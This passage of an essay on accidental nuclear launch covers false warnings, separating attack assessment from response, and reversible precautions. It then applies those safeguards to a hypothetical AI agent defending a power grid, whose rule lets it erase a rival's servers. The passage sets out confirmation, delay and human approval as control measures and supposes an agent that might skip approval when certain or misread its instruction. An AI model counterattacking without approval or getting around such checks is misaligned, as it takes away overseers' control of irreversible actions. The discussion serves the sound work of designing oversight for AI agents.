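He also opposed helping Russia repair its warning system, which had deteriorated badly by 2006. Better equipment would produce fewer false alarms, but officers might trust it more than it deserved. Suppose an old system produces two serious false alarms a year and leaders would act on one in 1,000, which gives 0.002 mistaken launches a year. If a new system produces one false alarm every two years but leaders would act on one in 100, mistaken launches rise to 0.005 a year, more than double the old rate, even though false alarms fall by three-quarters.

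These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much trust rises after an upgrade. Distrust is also harmful if it leads officers to dismiss a real attack. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch: A Case for Unilateral Action*, on Stanford University's website, Podvig recommended helping Russia adapt its procedures to the loss of early warning. He expected this to move Russia away from launch on warning. That shift would avoid both problems if enough of Russia's forces could survive an attack.

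### Separating assessment from response

Hart and Goldwater wanted to separate attack assessment from response. This separation protects the assessment, because an officer who is preparing to launch has reason to want a quick answer, while one who only assesses the warning can concentrate on whether it is true.

The senators had considered placing the whole warning system under Strategic Air Command because the system's management was neglected and split among several commands. They concluded that one commander should manage the equipment, but that the decision about whether an attack was under way should stay separate. Everyone they asked agreed, although they admitted there had been "little or no formal study" of the question.

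The main objection to using separate commands is that passing a judgement from one to the other takes time and gives an enemy another link to break. Sending the sensor data to both commands at the same time reduces the delay but does not protect the link. Separation also achieves little if the second command accepts whatever the first reports.

Rules about which forces may move on unconfirmed data, such as the Joint Chiefs' orders of June 1980, protect against a different mistake. But a strict rule could leave bombers on the ground during a real attack, so Hart and Goldwater defended Strategic Air Command's authority to send crews to their aircraft early.

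### Steps that governments can undo

Some precautions, such as starting a bomber's engines, are easy to undo if the warning proves false. However, an enemy may mistake them for preparations to attack. Keeping the aircraft on the ground until the warning is confirmed makes this less likely, as does telling the other government what is happening.

A ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch, but a government might be able to destroy it in flight. Test missiles carry equipment that lets safety officers destroy them if they go off course. Some proposals would fit similar equipment to deployed missiles, so that a coded signal could destroy them after a mistaken launch. In the earlier example, the agent launched after two minutes of false data, and the officers rejected the warning almost four minutes later. A signal sent then could have destroyed the missiles long before they landed.

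No public evidence shows that the United States or Russia has adopted this idea. Military planners would worry that an enemy might steal the codes and destroy the whole retaliatory force. Giving each missile its own code would make that harder, but even a small doubt could weaken deterrence. The other country might also detect the launch and fire before it learned that the missiles had been destroyed. Leaders who believed they could undo a launch might order one sooner.

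### The same safeguards for an AI agent

An AI agent with a precommitted response can have similar safeguards. For example, suppose an agent that defends a power grid has an original rule to erase a rival's servers if monitoring software reports an attack from those servers for two minutes. The table shows the same revised rule for this agent and for a missile force.

| Part of the rule | Missile force | AI agent defending a power grid |
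|---|---|---|
| Signal | Warning computers report more than 100 missiles | Monitoring software reports an attack from a rival's servers |
| Independent confirmation | Satellites and radars, read directly, also detect missiles | Equipment in the power stations, read directly, also shows interference |
| Revocable first step | Bomber crews start their engines, and the order expires after 15 minutes unless an officer renews it | The agent cuts outside connections, which reopen after 15 minutes unless an engineer renews the order |
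| Fixed delay | No launch until after the warheads should have landed | No counterattack for one hour |
| Human approval | The president sees the separate sensor readings and decides | An official sees the separate readings and decides |

Suppose test data enters the live system, as it did in November 1979. The satellites and radars are working and detect no missiles, so the bomber crews do not move. Similarly, the equipment in the power stations shows nothing unusual, so the agent leaves the connections open. If the second source is not working, the rule should send the warning to a person instead of treating the missing data as evidence either way.

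If both sources are wrong, the first step goes ahead, but it only uses some fuel or briefly cuts outside connections. During the delay, people may discover the mistake because no warheads land or the power stations keep running normally. If they don't, the official still has to approve the counterattack.

Each safeguard affects deterrence by changing the chance of punishing an attacker and the chance of punishing an innocent country. In the earlier example, an automatic system punished 90 per cent of real attacks and punished an innocent country 10 per cent of the time. The next table adds the safeguards one at a time, using illustrative figures and assuming that errors are independent.

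| Safeguard added | Punishment after an attack | Punishment without an attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Confirmation, which passes 95% of real alarms and 5% of false ones | 85.5% | 0.5% | 85 points |
| A revocable first step | 85.5% | 0.5% | 85 points |
| A delay, which prevents retaliation after 10% of attacks and exposes half of the remaining false alarms | 77% | 0.25% | 77 points |
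| Human approval, which rejects 10% of real alarms and 90% of false ones | 69% | 0.025% | 69 points |

Confirmation strengthens deterrence here because it makes punishment depend more closely on whether an attack has happened. The first step punishes nobody, so it does not change the figures, but it could alarm a rival who sees it. Cutting one's own connections is less likely to do so than sending bombers into the air.

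Delay and human approval weaken deterrence, but together with confirmation they make mistaken retaliation 400 times rarer. The 69 per cent chance of retaliation is still far above the roughly 1 per cent that was enough to deter the attacker in an earlier example. Deterrence could weaken much more if one strike could kill the only person able to approve a response, or destroy the means of responding during the delay. Several officials in different places could hold the authority to approve a response, though each additional official might approve one by mistake.

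How long a country can delay its response depends on how long the means of responding would survive an attack. A country that wanted to keep launch on warning could not wait for warheads to land. If confirmation arrived ten minutes after an ICBM launch, Blair's timeline would leave about eight minutes before the president's order had to go out. A missile fired from a nearby submarine might leave no time. The grid's defenders can wait an hour only if their means of counterattack would survive an hour of real attack.

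A written instruction to wait has the weakness Podvig saw in promises not to launch on warning. The agent could still act if it misread the instruction or if someone changed it during an alarm. If the passwords for the counterattack are on a separate system that only the official can open, the agent cannot skip the approval, even if it is certain the attack is real.
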